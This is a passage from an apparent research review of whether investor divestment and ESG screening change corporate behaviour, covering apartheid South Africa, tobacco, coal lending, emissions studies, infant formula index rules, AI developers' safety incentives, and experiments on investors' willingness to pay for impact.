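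Other observers at the time also doubted that sanctions did much harm. The CIA's *South Africa* (1986) judged that two decades of preparation had insulated the domestic economy fairly well, though they had greatly reduced its potential for growth, and noted that the problem of short-term debt remained unresolved. *U.S. Sanctions on South Africa*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank opposed to sanctions, reported that most exporters had found new markets. But a 1989 article in the South African magazine Work in Progress argued that financial sanctions had been more successful than many similar campaigns because balance of payments problems hurt the economy immediately. These accounts are compatible, because an exporter can send its goods to a different country fairly easily, but a country that owes $14 billion within months can't easily find new lenders when all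 its old ones have become afraid to lend.

It is less clear how much the campaign influenced the banks' decision. Chase had ordinary commercial reasons to stop lending to a country with a collapsing currency, and a Citibank report in March 1985 had already expressed doubt that South Africa could refinance its debts. Ansar and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive, partly because many other countries had debt crises in the 1980s. Hirsch thought that sanctions had added to the economic pressure on the regime, and that economic weakness was more likely than growth to force it into serious reform.

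The reforms began after Botha had a stroke and resigned in 1989. By then the government also faced sustained resistance at home, and the Cold War, which had given it a claim on Western support, was ending. The cut in bank lending very probably mattered more than the sale of shares, but nobody has established how much either hastened the end of apartheid.

### Tobacco: who sold, and the sin stock premium

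Tobacco divestment began with organisations whose purpose conflicted with investing in cigarette companies. In the 1980s the American Cancer Society, the American Public Health Association and the World Health Organization divested. Harvard announced in May 1990 that it had sold nearly $58 million of tobacco investments, citing the dangers of smoking and the aggressive marketing of cigarettes to teenagers and in poor countries. Public pension funds followed in the mid-1990s, and Massachusetts passed a law requiring complete divestment. A company could have addressed Harvard's complaint about marketing, but most of these investors objected to the product itself, so a company could have satisfied them only by leaving the cigarette business.

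Ansar and colleagues counted only about 80 organisations and funds, out of a possible 1,000 or so, that had substantially divested from tobacco over three decades. These investors had sold about $5 billion of holdings, compared with the big tobacco companies' total value of about $500 billion in 2013. The comparison somewhat understates the scale of the sales, because the $5 billion is not adjusted for later price changes, but the amount was small by any reasonable measure.

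Many more investors avoided tobacco without announcing it. In *The price of sin*, Hong and Kacperczyk (2009) studied the stocks of American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies, which investors call sin stocks. They found that institutions subject to social norms, such as pension plans, held less of these stocks than mutual funds and hedge funds did. A summary of an earlier version, TIAS's *The price of sin* (2008), puts institutional ownership of sin stocks about 13% below that of other companies, and reports that an average of 2.1 analysts followed each sin stock, compared with 2.5 for the average company.

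Hong and Kacperczyk tested whether this avoidance raised later returns by comparing sin stocks with similar companies in businesses such as food, drink and entertainment. From 1926 to 2006, the sin stocks returned 2.5% more a year after adjustment for risk, according to NYU Stern's *New Study Finds That Investors Gain 2.5% a Year*.

That is 250 basis points, far more than the models predict. Suppose sin stocks make up 2% of the market, are as volatile as the market and have a correlation of 0.5 with other shares. Berk and van Binsbergen's formula then implies that a boycott by 30% of investors would raise the companies' cost of capital by about 4 basis points. Allowing for inelastic demand might raise this to 40. Either boycotts matter much more than the models predict, or most of the premium has another cause.

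Luo and Balvers (2017), in *Social Screens and Systematic Investor Boycott Risk*, defend the boycott explanation. The number of investors who boycott changes over time, which makes the shunned shares rise and fall together, and the remaining owners want extra return for bearing this common risk. Luo and Balvers found that this premium varied with the relative wealth of responsible investors and remained when they accounted for the risk of lawsuits, neglect by analysts or the difficulty of trading the shares.

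*Sin Stocks Revisited* (Blitz and Fabozzi, 2017) gives a different explanation for the higher returns on sin stocks. Shares in companies that are very profitable and invest cautiously have tended to earn higher returns in general, and tobacco companies usually have both characteristics. When Blitz and Fabozzi adjusted for them, the sin premium was no longer statistically significant. If they are right, investors could have earned similar returns on equally profitable and cautious companies that nobody shunned, and the returns on sin stocks are not evidence that boycotts raise the cost of capital.

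The investors who stayed away gave up money. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, stopped investing in tobacco in 2001. Its consultant Wilshire estimated that this had cost the fund about $3 billion by the end of 2014, but the board voted in 2016 to keep the ban and extend it to money run by outside managers. The estimate doesn't show that tobacco companies had to pay more for capital, since their shares may have done well because profits exceeded expectations.

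### How law changed the tobacco industry

A higher cost of capital would have put little pressure on cigarette companies anyway, because they generate much more cash than they need to invest. Their earnings grew strongly between 1995 and 2012. Smokers in rich countries bought fewer cigarettes, but the companies raised prices and expanded in poorer countries.

Legislatures and courts were mainly responsible for changes in the tobacco industry's conduct. The Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969 banned cigarette advertisements from American television and radio. Mississippi sued the industry in 1994 to recover the cost of treating smokers, and most other states followed. In the Master Settlement Agreement of 1998, the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop using billboards, cartoon characters and marketing aimed at young people. Governments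 also raised cigarette taxes repeatedly. Economists commonly estimate that a 10% increase in price reduces smoking in rich countries by about 4%.

Ansar and colleagues treat the 1969 act as the first of several laws that followed from the stigmatisation of tobacco. Stigma may well have helped pass the act, but the stigma came from medical evidence rather than divestment, since the health organisations did not divest until the 1980s. In the 1990s, regulation seems to have caused some of the divestment. Several public pension funds sold partly because the Food and Drug Administration moved towards regulating tobacco in 1994, which made the companies' future profits less certain.

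### Fossil fuels: commitments and share prices

In 2012 the climate group 350.org asked institutions to stop making new investments in fossil fuel companies immediately and to sell their existing holdings within five years. It wanted the companies to leave most of their reserves in the ground and governments to pass measures such as a carbon tax or a ban on new drilling. Its co-founder Bill McKibben presented the campaign mainly as a way to create moral outrage and treated the financial effect as secondary.

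American university endowments had only 2% to 3% of their assets in fossil fuel shares. Ansar and colleagues calculated that if every university endowment and public pension fund had divested, they would have sold $240 billion to $600 billion of oil and gas shares and about half as much debt. Commitments eventually spread well beyond these institutions, and by 2023 the campaign's own database listed about 1,600 institutions with more than $40 trillion in assets. But that figure counts everything the institutions own, and many of them promised to give up only coal or the most polluting kinds of oil.

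Ansar and colleagues expected divestment to have a negligible direct effect on the value of oil and gas companies. They cite a study which found that joining a stock index permanently raised a company's share price, but leaving one did not permanently lower it, perhaps because investors still remembered the company. They expected a larger effect on coal companies, which are smaller and whose shares trade less.

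In *The Impact of Divestment Announcements on the Share Price of Fossil Fuel Stocks* (2019), Dordi and Weber used an event study of the 200 companies with the largest fossil fuel reserves and found that share prices fell abnormally in the days around some prominent divestment announcements. A fall over a few days could reflect a temporary surplus of sellers or new expectations about climate policy, and neither would mean a lasting increase in the companies' cost of capital.

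### Do high emitters pay more for capital?

A larger literature is about whether investors demand a higher return from companies with high emissions, called a carbon premium. *Do Investors Care about Carbon Risk?* (Bolton and Kacperczyk, 2021) found that American companies with higher total emissions, or faster growth in emissions, earned higher returns, after adjusting for size and other characteristics known to predict returns. The premium did not depend on emissions intensity, which is emissions divided by sales. Institutions mostly screened on intensity, and only in a few industries, so Bolton and Kacperczyk thought the premium was compensation for climate risk rather than a result of exclusion.

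In *Are Carbon Emissions Associated with Stock Returns?* (2024), Aswani, Raghunandan and Rajgopal questioned whether the premium exists. Many companies do not disclose their emissions, so data vendors estimate them from figures such as sales. Aswani and colleagues found that returns were correlated with these estimates but not with the emissions that companies disclosed. The apparent premium might therefore reflect only companies' growth. Bolton and Kacperczyk replied that total emissions were still the right measure of a company's exposure to climate policy.

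*Carbon Returns across the Globe* (Zhang, 2025) found that high emitters in the United States had earned lower returns than low emitters in recent years, once it accounted for the months that pass before investors learn a company's emissions. Because emissions rise with sales, a study that matches this year's emissions with this year's returns is partly using sales figures that investors did not yet have.

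Poor past returns on high emitters' shares don't prove that these companies have cheap capital. As more investors reject a stock, its price falls and returns are poor, and only later buyers can expect better ones. Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor argued in *Dissecting Green Returns* (2022) that green shares had done well in the preceding decade because concern about the climate rose unexpectedly, and that investors should expect lower returns from them in future. Past returns are a poor guide to the cost of capital while opinion is changing, and this literature does not yet show that divestment made capital noticeably more expensive for oil companies.

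### Banks that stopped lending to coal

The evidence on bank loans is stronger. In 2013 Ansar and colleagues advised campaigners to focus on debt because lending was less decentralised than the stock market, and they expected marginal coal projects to suffer most. Many lenders and investors later restricted their funding of coal. In *200 and Counting*, IEEFA, an energy research institute that favours the transition away from fossil fuels, counts more than 200 financial institutions with coal exit policies.

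Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, studied what happened to coal companies when their banks restricted lending to them. They scored the strength of each bank's policy, because some banks refused nearly all coal business while others gave up very little. They then combined the strength and timing of these policies with existing relationships between banks and coal companies, as an earlier draft, *Can Finance Save the World?* (2023), explains. A company was heavily exposed if its usual banks adopted strict policies. If exposed companies borrow less afterwards than unexposed ones, a general fall in demand for coal can't be the whole explanation.

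Companies exposed to bank exit policies lost financing and replaced only a limited amount of it with other lenders or other kinds of capital. Their coal power plants were also more likely to retire. The published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* estimates that the policies reduced emissions from energy production by 0.62 gigatons of carbon dioxide equivalent, down from about one gigaton in the 2024 draft. That reduction is about 4% of the roughly 15 gigatons the world's coal emits each year.

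The main weakness of this result is that banks were more likely to restrict coal if their home country was already moving away from it, and banks tend to lend to companies near home. Some exposed plants may therefore have closed because of local carbon prices or pollution rules. Even so, comparing companies according to their banks comes much closer to isolating the effect of finance than anything in the South African or tobacco record.

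The result also contradicts the assumption that another financier will always replace the lost funding. Coal companies often depend on a few banks that know their business, and a new lender would have to assess a plant that might close early.

Lenders can reverse their commitments, too. *Net growth via more coal power* (Oplas, 2025), a newspaper column that welcomed the exits, reported that six large American banks and six Canadian ones had left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance by March 2025. The alliance, whose members had pledged to align their lending with climate targets, closed that October. A bank that leaves such a group can keep its own coal policy, but fewer peers are then watching whether it does.

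Oil and gas companies changed much less than campaigners wanted. Several European producers set targets to reduce output or invest in renewable energy, but some later scaled them back. In 2025 BP raised planned spending on oil and gas and cut it for renewables. Some mining companies satisfied investors by disposing of their coal mines. Anglo American separated its South African coal mines into a new company, Thungela, in 2021, and the mines continued to operate.

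Coal use fell sharply in the United States and much of Europe, but cheap gas, cheaper wind and solar power, pollution rules and, in Europe, carbon prices all contributed to the decline. American power companies had begun to replace coal with shale gas before 350.org called for divestment. Worldwide coal consumption reached a record in 2024.

### Does stigma bring regulation?

Ansar and colleagues argued that the direct effects of fossil fuel divestment would be tiny compared with the effects of stigma. When respected institutions sell a company's shares for moral reasons, they may persuade politicians that restricting the company is acceptable or even popular. Investors who have no moral objection must then consider that a new law might pass. If they come to believe there is a 20% chance of a carbon tax that would halve a company's profits, its expected profits fall by 10%, and its value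 falls by about as much, even if the endowments that sold its shares together owned less than 1% of it.

South Africa is the most convincing example. Activists campaigned for years at universities, in churches and in city councils, and divestment gave local politicians something concrete to vote on long before Congress acted. In 1986 Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act against President Reagan's wishes, banning new American investment and bank loans.

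The best evidence on fossil fuel divestment concerns its effect on public debate. In *Bill McKibben's Influence on U.S. Climate Change Discourse* (2019), Schifeling and Hoffman analysed about 42,000 news articles. They found that as the divestment campaign gained attention, previously marginal but more moderate ideas, such as a carbon tax, became more prominent. A radical demand can make a less radical one seem reasonable. Supporters cited in a University of Cambridge report similarly argue that divestment brought terms such as "stranded assets", meaning reserves or plants that lose their value early, into common use. Critics cited in the same report call divestment a hollow gesture and say institutions should do something more likely to achieve substantial change.

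Newspaper discussion of a carbon tax does not ensure that Congress will pass one, and the United States still has no federal carbon tax. Its largest climate law, passed in 2022, relied mainly on subsidies for clean energy, many of which Congress repealed in 2025. Stigma can also provoke laws that protect the targeted industry. In 2021, Texas passed a law that requires state funds to divest from financial companies that boycott fossil fuels.

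Ansar and colleagues support their claim by observing that nearly every campaign they reviewed succeeded in lobbying for restrictive laws, but their own summary of outcomes supports it less well. It lists no indirect effect for the campaigns against gambling, nuclear power and biotechnology, and most arms companies escaped disapproval. For the campaign over atrocities in Darfur, it lists the Sudan Accountability and Divestment Act of 2007. A central purpose of that law was to let states and cities divest, so it is poor evidence that divestment leads to other kinds of regulation. Oil production in Sudan continued because Chinese and other Asian state companies were willing to do it.

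Their estimate of how much stigma could reduce an oil company's value is also weak. They point out that Rosneft, the Russian state-controlled producer, was worth $88 billion in 2013, while ExxonMobil, which pumped slightly less oil, was worth $407 billion. They attribute the gap to the stigma of Rosneft's poor governance. But investors had good reason to fear that the Russian state would take Rosneft's profits, and moral disapproval of ExxonMobil would not create a similar risk.

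### What case histories can establish

These histories can rule out some explanations. Share sales did not deprive the tobacco industry of money, because its profits kept growing, and they can't have caused an advertising law that came a decade earlier. It is much harder to measure a positive effect from these histories, because the public anger that leads a university to sell its shares also leads customers to boycott, juries to award damages and legislators to regulate. All of these tend to happen together whether or not the sale contributes anything.

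The choice of cases also biases the evidence. Historians and campaigners write about South Africa because apartheid ended, and far fewer study campaigns that faded away. A fairer test would compare companies that faced the same laws and public opinion but different pressure from investors. Green and Vallee came close to this because coal companies happened to have different banks. The share boycotts don't allow this comparison because investors usually rejected an entire industry at once.

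## How companies behaved when financing costs or screens changed

Economists have compared thousands of companies whose financing costs or shareholders changed, often for reasons outside the companies' control. Some found that companies improved under pressure, and others found no change. One much-discussed result is that more expensive capital makes a polluting company dirtier.

### Why expensive capital might make a polluter worse

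In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue (2026) define impact elasticity as the change in a company's environmental impact due to a change in its cost of capital. They measure impact by emissions intensity, or the tons of greenhouse gas a company emits per million dollars of sales, including emissions from the power it buys. If a company emits more per dollar of sales when its capital becomes more expensive, its impact elasticity is negative.

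Hartzmark and Shue express elasticities in tons of emissions instead of the usual percentages because companies' emissions differ so widely. Their 2024 draft compares the insurer Travelers, which emitted 33,477 tons in 2021, with Martin Marietta, a supplier of building materials, which emitted about 5.1 million. If Travelers eliminated all of its emissions, the reduction would be less than 1% of what Martin Marietta emits. Martin Marietta had paid for cleaner production methods, and if it reversed its gains since 2016, it would add about a million tons a year, 30 times the emissions of Travelers.

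Cleaner production usually requires new equipment, which costs money now and pays back over many years. Suppose a cement company can keep its old kiln, which will earn $10 million a year indefinitely, or switch to a cleaner one, which will earn $5 million next year and 4% more each year after that. A steadily growing income is worth next year's amount divided by the cost of capital minus the growth rate. At a cost of capital of 8%, each option is worth $125 million. At 9%, the old kiln is worth $111 million and the cleaner one only $100 million, so the company keeps the old one.

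Financial distress strengthens this preference. A company that may fail to pay its debts next year has little use for savings in ten years' time. It may also struggle to raise money for a good project, because much of the benefit would go to its existing lenders, whose loans would become more likely to be repaid. Economists call this problem debt overhang. But the company can save cash immediately by spending less on pollution control.

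### How Hartzmark and Shue measured the response

Hartzmark and Shue used data on American listed companies from 2002 to 2020 and sorted the companies each year by emissions intensity in the previous year. The dirtiest fifth, which they call brown, emitted an average of 1,309 tons per million dollars of sales, compared with about five tons for the cleanest fifth, which they call green.

Changes in financing costs caused by responsible investors alone would have provided too little data, so the study examined many other changes in financing conditions and assumed that companies would respond to divestment in the same way.

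Hartzmark and Shue began with share returns, since a company whose shares have done well can usually raise money more cheaply. But investors might have bid up the shares because they expected the company to become cleaner, which would reverse cause and effect. The researchers therefore also used the returns of other companies in the same industry, which one company's emissions plans should hardly affect.

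Returns also depend on how well a business is doing, so they used several methods to separate the cost of capital from business conditions:

- They estimated each company's implied cost of capital, which is the rate of return that makes its forecast cash flows worth exactly its current market value.
- They compared heavily indebted companies with less indebted ones when their industries became less profitable. The same bad year brings an indebted company closer to bankruptcy.
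- They used changes in investors' appetite for dividends. When dividends are popular, the shares of companies that pay large ones rise for reasons unrelated to how those companies make cement.

According to Powell's *Does ESG divestment cut emissions?*, the 2026 version also uses the share of companies' long-term debt that fell due during the 2007 credit crisis. A company with a lot of debt due then had to refinance on bad terms, often because of a repayment date it had agreed to years before.

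These are some of the main results from the 2024 draft, with emissions in tons per million dollars of sales:

| Change in financing conditions | Later change at brown companies | Later change at green companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rest of the industry returns 10% | −13 | −1 |
| Company's share return is among the worst tenth | +74 | −4 |
| Earnings barely cover interest, or fail to | +41 | −5 |
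| Bankruptcy score is among the worst tenth | +45 | 0 |
| Implied cost of capital rises one percentage point | +6 | No clear change |

Brown companies' response to share returns more than doubled over five years, so it was not just a delay in cutting production after sales fell. However, the effects are modest relative to these companies' emissions. Brown companies in distress increased their emissions intensity by about 3% to 6% of the brown average, and a rise of one percentage point in the cost of capital increased it by less than 0.5%.

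Divestment at present levels would have a far smaller effect. If it raises the cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, as Berk and van Binsbergen calculated, brown companies would emit an extra 0.03 tons per million dollars of sales. Even a rise of 30 basis points would add only about 2 tons to the average of 1,309. The result is mainly a reason for caution about pressure strong enough to threaten a company's survival.

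### Disputes over the result

A company can emit more per dollar of sales and still emit less in total. Green and Vallee found that coal companies retired power plants after their banks stopped lending. If an owner closes one of its two plants and neglects the filters on the other, its emissions per dollar of sales may rise, but its total emissions will probably fall. Hartzmark and Shue accept that a large enough increase in the cost of capital will shrink a company and its emissions. They object that society also loses the company's output, and an insurer can't replace missing cement or food.

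The 2026 version illustrates this with two imaginary companies, one brown and one green, each with $35 billion in sales. Powell reports that if investors create a one-percentage-point gap between the companies' costs of capital, total emissions rise by 83,720 tons when the companies are in different industries. Customers who need cement can't use software instead, so the brown company sells nearly as much as before and produces its goods less cleanly. If the companies are in the same industry, customers can switch to the cleaner one, and emissions fall by 18,326 tons. Both changes are tiny compared with the brown company's emissions of about 46 million tons, so the example is better evidence about which strategy to prefer than about how much either would achieve.

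Measuring emissions against sales causes another problem. If the price of steel falls by a fifth, a steelmaker's emissions per dollar of sales rise by a quarter even if its output and emissions stay the same. Its share price will probably fall too, so part of the apparent response to poor returns may come from lower product prices. The dividend test is less vulnerable to this. When dividends were popular, brown companies that paid large ones cut their emissions per dollar of sales by an extra 2.6%.

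The emissions data are also open to question, because Hartzmark and Shue rely partly on a vendor's estimates, which Aswani and colleagues criticised for tracking companies' sales. Hartzmark and Shue found similar but less precise results when they used only companies that reported their own emissions.

The most important dispute is about incentives. A credit crisis raises a company's cost of capital however the company behaves, but investors can lower it for a company that cleans up. Chittaro, Piazzesi and colleagues (2026), in *Asset returns as carbon taxes*, show in a model that if all investors require higher returns from companies with higher emissions, companies respond as they would to a carbon tax. They estimate that current differences in returns amount to a tax of only about $10 per ton of carbon dioxide.

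Investors who don't care about emissions can greatly weaken this incentive. In the model, green investors who hold 98% of wealth, and whose preferences are equivalent to a $100 tax, achieve only half the tax's reduction in emissions. Investors with the other 2% end up owning the dirtiest companies, which then have no financial reason to change. Green investors do much better by subsidising electricity companies that can easily switch fuels, with the largest subsidies for the cleanest. With only 2% of wealth, they can use these subsidies to achieve about a quarter of the tax's effect.

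Some evidence suggests that managers notice such differences. *Climate Capitalists* finds that between 2016 and 2023, companies with greener investments perceived their cost of capital as about one percentage point lower than browner companies did. That is more than 200 times Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate. These perceptions matter because managers use them to choose projects, even if the market would charge them something different. Companies in sectors with a wider gap also pledged larger emissions cuts, although a pledge is much weaker evidence than an actual cut.

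Hartzmark and Shue agree that incentives could work, but they found that sustainable funds rarely offered them to the companies with the most emissions to cut. The funds bought more shares in companies that cut their emissions by a large percentage, unless those companies were brown. They held less than the market proportion of even the cleanest fifth of companies in dirty industries. In 2020, livestock producers had 7% of their normal weight in these funds, while insurers had 232%.

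### Do ESG funds improve the companies they own?

A fund may own well-behaved companies because it selected them or because its ownership made them behave better (a treatment effect). *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?* (Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues, 2023) separated these explanations using American data from 2010 to 2019. It tracked 18 measures of conduct, including toxic releases, workplace injuries, board diversity and employees' ratings of their employer.

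Socially responsible funds clearly favoured companies that already behaved well. Companies in which these funds' ownership was one standard deviation higher had roughly half the emissions per dollar of sales. The funds did not favour companies that had recently improved unless those companies had become some of the best.

Heath and colleagues tested for a treatment effect using the star ratings Morningstar gives funds for past performance. A fund that just earns an extra star is nearly identical to one that just misses it, but it attracts more money and can buy more shares in the companies it favours. Those companies gain responsible shareholders for a reason unrelated to their own conduct.

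Heath and colleagues found that these companies did not significantly improve, even two or three years later. Although 81% of responsible funds claimed to press companies for better conduct, the results were nearly identical for funds that made no such claim. The extra ownership did not lead to more shareholder proposals on environmental or social issues either. Heath and colleagues calculated that their tests could have detected a meaningful improvement, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain the result.

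Gantchev, Giannetti and Li (2022), in *Does Money Talk?*, studied what companies around the world did after bad publicity about problems such as pollution, child labour or poor working conditions. They classified institutional investors as conscious of environmental and social issues if their portfolios had average ESG ratings in the top third. After bad news, these investors sold more than others, but the total sold was small. Share prices fell further at companies with more of these investors, perhaps because the market expected more of them to sell after another incident.

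These companies then improved more than others if their managers' pay depended heavily on the share price. Among such companies, those with one standard deviation more conscious ownership cut their emissions per dollar of revenue by 36.5% more than other companies, and their environmental and social scores improved by 7.2% more. Conscious shareholders later returned to the companies that improved. Having more sales in countries that care about these issues did not lead to improvement, so fear of losing customers is unlikely to explain why companies improved.

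The two studies' results probably differ mainly because they tested different kinds of pressure. A fund that receives an extra star buys more shares, which does not threaten managers. After a scandal, managers have a specific problem to fix and may lose investors if they don't. Gantchev and colleagues also counted many large institutions that do not call themselves responsible investors, and these can own much more of a company than specialist funds do.

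Heath and colleagues have the stronger evidence about cause, because narrowly earning a star is close to random. The conscious investors in the other study chose which companies to own, and may have chosen ones whose managers were already more likely to respond to criticism. A difference of 36.5% is also surprisingly large considering how few investors sold. Extra money from ESG funds probably changes little by itself, but a credible threat to sell can probably persuade some managers to fix a particular problem. How much the threat improves their conduct remains uncertain.

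A few ESG funds may also make a difference even if the average fund does not. Lowry, Wang and Wei, as described by Powell, compared ESG funds by how much their managers' fees would rise if a company they owned became more valuable. Analysts at fund families with a stronger incentive were 54% more likely to ask about environmental or social issues on earnings calls, though only about one call in fifteen normally included such a question. After a sudden change in fund flows in 2016, emissions fell significantly at companies favoured by the funds with stronger incentives, but not at those favoured by other ESG funds.

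*Impact Trickles Down* (Chang and Hong, 2026) suggests another reason why studies of individual companies might miss an effect. In their theory, the most productive companies can replace investors who leave with others who care only about profit. Less productive companies then find it harder to attract those profit-driven investors, so they have more reason to reduce harm to keep their other investors. A study of only the companies that investors left would find no improvement, even though the departures had changed conduct at other companies.

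### Selling the dirty plant

A company can also satisfy investors by selling the assets they object to. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, used government records of toxic releases to follow 1,105 American industrial plants that changed hands between 2000 and 2020. As Powell reports, pollution at these plants did not fall relative to pollution at comparable plants that kept their owners. The tests were precise enough to detect quite small changes.

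The sellers nevertheless received much higher environmental ratings and became about 5 percentage points less likely to face enforcement by the Environmental Protection Agency. Their share prices rose by an average of 2.5% when they announced a sale, and by more if the plant was especially dirty. The buyers were usually companies under less scrutiny, and many already did business with the seller.

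In *Brown Capital (Re)Allocation*, Darmouni and Zhang traced the owners of European coal plants and found that shareholders in listed companies owned much less coal capacity after 2015, mainly because the companies scaled down their plants rather than selling them. State investors, however, did sell plants to private companies. Europe's carbon price made coal less profitable for every owner, which may explain why the listed companies mostly didn't sell.

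### A standard that companies could meet

FTSE4Good's rules for infant formula are probably the best example of a screen that gave companies a specific target. Formula can be dangerous where water is unsafe or where poor families dilute it to make it last. In 1981 the World Health Organization adopted a code under which manufacturers should not advertise formula to the public or give free samples to mothers. After FTSE4Good began in 2001, the large manufacturers stayed out of the index because they did not meet its marketing standard.

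In 2010 the index provider FTSE introduced new criteria that infant formula manufacturers could realistically meet. They focus on countries with high child mortality or malnutrition, where a company must not promote formula for babies under 12 months. The company must also put senior management in charge of compliance, disclose how it lobbies on the subject and accept outside checks. The accounting firm PwC visits the company's headquarters and its operations in two of the high-risk countries, and FTSE can remove a company that fails to comply.

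Nestlé, which campaigners first boycotted in 1977, became the first large infant formula manufacturer to qualify for the FTSE4Good index in March 2011, and Danone and Reckitt qualified later. Nestlé published more about its lobbying and about breaches of its marketing rules, and extended the rules to the formula business it bought from Pfizer in 2012.

The index probably didn't influence Nestlé through the company's share price, since Berk and van Binsbergen could not detect a price gain when companies joined FTSE4Good. Official approval may have mattered more to a company with such a damaged reputation. National laws and the boycott were also pressing for some of the same changes, so those changes can't be credited to the index alone. Evidence from a different part of the index supports the idea that a threat of removal can work. Mackenzie, Rees and Rodionova (2013), in *Do Responsible Investment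 Indices Improve Corporate Social Responsibility?*, found that companies facing this threat were more likely to meet FTSE4Good's standard for environmental management.

Campaigners such as Baby Milk Action argue that Nestlé qualified for the index because FTSE lowered the standard. The WHO code applies in every country, while the index criteria cover only those with high child mortality. The criteria also leave out milks for children over 12 months, which companies often sell under the same brands as infant formula. PwC visits only a couple of countries at a time, and campaigners have continued to document breaches elsewhere. In 2021 the Access to Nutrition Initiative, which rates food companies, found that none of the large manufacturers it assessed fully complied with the code. The criteria probably improved company policies and supervision, but harmful marketing continued.

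### Would an AI developer react like a cement company?

The largest technology companies can pay for safety testing out of profits, so a somewhat higher cost of capital would give them little reason to cut it. Suppose careful testing today would save a developer from a $10 billion legal settlement in ten years. At a cost of capital of 7.5%, avoiding that payment is worth $4.85 billion now. If a boycott by a tenth of investors raised the cost of capital to 7.98%, the highest of the earlier estimates, avoiding the payment would be worth $4.64 billion, only about 4% less.

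A developer that is running out of money has a much stronger reason to take risks. If it has six months of cash left, a three-month safety review could delay the product it needs to attract new funding. Its managers may also worry less about an accident in five years if the company might not survive that long. They may prefer products that earn money quickly, including ones that keep users talking to a chatbot for longer than is good for them. Nobody has measured how financial distress affects the safety conduct of AI developers.

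A shortage of money would also leave the developer with less computing power, so it might train less capable models or release fewer of them. As with coal companies, the total harm could fall even if the developer took less care with each model. Whether it does depends partly on which competitor gains the developer's customers, since people can switch chatbots much more easily than builders can replace cement. Hartzmark and Shue calculate that favouring the better companies within an industry works best when customers can switch easily between them.

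Most existing green screens choose companies by emissions, so they would not help investors do this. Hartzmark and Shue's 2024 draft notes that climate benchmarks tend to give extra weight to information technology. Money that leaves a cement maker because of its emissions could therefore go to an AI developer with poor safety practices.

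## Experiments with investors and with companies

Gantchev and colleagues could not rule out that conscious investors had picked companies whose managers listen to criticism. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide at random who receives an offer or a request. They have run several experiments on what investors will pay for, and at least one on whether companies do what a financial institution asks.

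### Paying for ten times the impact

In *Do Investors Care about Impact?* (2022), Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues recruited experienced private investors from a Dutch association that protects shareholders' interests. Each investor chose between two funds with the same risk and past returns. One fund reduced carbon dioxide emissions, because the researchers paid for verified reduction projects on its behalf. Each investor made this choice seven times with different fees, which showed the largest extra fee they would pay for this fund. The researchers invested €1,000 for each of ten randomly chosen participants according to their answers, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly.

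One group of 97 investors considered a fund that saved half a ton of carbon dioxide, and another group of 99 considered one that saved five tons. The first group would pay an average of €42 extra and the second €49, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). With about a hundred people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but not one close to tenfold.

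The investors had understood the offer, since 95% could recall exactly how much carbon the fund saved, and those offered five tons rated its contribution to the climate more highly. The method could also detect differences in what people would pay. When the funds differed in past returns rather than in carbon savings, investors would pay €13 for an advantage of half a percentage point a year and €121 for five points.

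Heeb and colleagues repeated the test with 118 dedicated impact investors, most of them wealthy, and found that experience made no difference. These investors would pay €48 for half a ton and €50 for five. Investors who saw both funds side by side distinguished between them slightly more, and would pay €31 for the half-ton fund and €40 for the five-ton fund. Others compared half a ton with a twentieth of a ton and would pay €37 for the half-ton fund, apparently because it was now the better of the two.

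*Financing Climate Protection* (Dertwinkel-Kalt, Eller and colleagues, 2026) found similar results in a larger experiment with 1,219 German retail investors, who would pay only about 20% more for ten times the impact. Some participants saw the impact as a rating of up to five green leaves, on either a strict scale or a lenient one. They would generally pay more for a fund with more leaves even if it saved the same amount of carbon, though the difference was statistically clear only for the fund with the smaller impact. The strict scale also made people more sensitive to impact. Among investors who saw it, 21% would pay more than twice as much for ten times the impact, compared with 14% of those who saw only text and 9% of those who saw the lenient scale.

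### Paying when the purchase changes nothing

Perhaps these investors cared about consequences but found it hard to value a ton of carbon. In *The moral preferences of investors*, Bonnefon, Landier and colleagues (2025) avoided that difficulty by measuring social impact in dollars. They recruited people online and kept the 832 who passed a quiz on the rules. Each participant bid for shares in three invented companies. One gave part of its profit to a charity, one took money from the charity and paid it to its shareholders, and one did neither. After each bid, a computer drew a random price, and the participant bought the share at that price if the bid was higher. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the share is worth to them.

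In the first version, the company gave money to the charity or took money from it whether or not the participant bought the share. Someone who cared only about the charity should have ignored the donation, since paying more for the share just sent money to the experimenters. But participants bid 37 cents more for every dollar that went to charity. They bid only 61 cents more for every dollar of dividend, which suggests that they were not fully attentive. Adjusting for this, Bonnefon and colleagues estimate that owning the share of a company that gave a dollar to charity was worth 61 cents to them (0.37 divided by 0.61).

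In the second version, the charity gained or lost money only if the participant bought the share. Participants then bid 55 cents more per dollar, which was not significantly different from the 37 cents in the first version (p = 0.13). Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that investors want companies that match their values and that there is no evidence that they seek impact. The first conclusion is much better supported than the second. The data are compatible with a moderate concern for impact, because the estimate rose by about half when the purchase affected the charity, and among college graduates it rose from 33 to 55 cents (p = 0.08).

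At the end, 718 participants also had the option to donate to the charity directly. Only about a quarter did, and offering the option did not significantly reduce what people bid for generous companies. The pattern was the same when the stakes were five times as large, but participants were still dealing with only a few dollars, and many did not own stocks. People might behave differently with their retirement savings.

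Bonnefon's participants raised their bids in proportion to the donation, whereas the Dutch investors barely responded to the amount of carbon. Heeb and colleagues suggest that people calculate when a benefit is expressed in money, but respond to tons of carbon mainly with a feeling about whether the investment is good.

Outside an experiment, investors have to judge whether their money changes anything. Heeb, Kölbel and Weder (2025), in *Beliefs About the Climate Impact of Green Investing*, asked 2,101 German retail investors and 182 academics who study the subject about a real climate fund. Among the investors, 76% agreed that putting €10,000 into the fund for ten years would make a relevant contribution to cutting emissions, while 62% of the academics disagreed. The median investor thought the investment would offset 10% of one person's carbon footprint. The academics' median was 2%, and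 their most common answer was zero.

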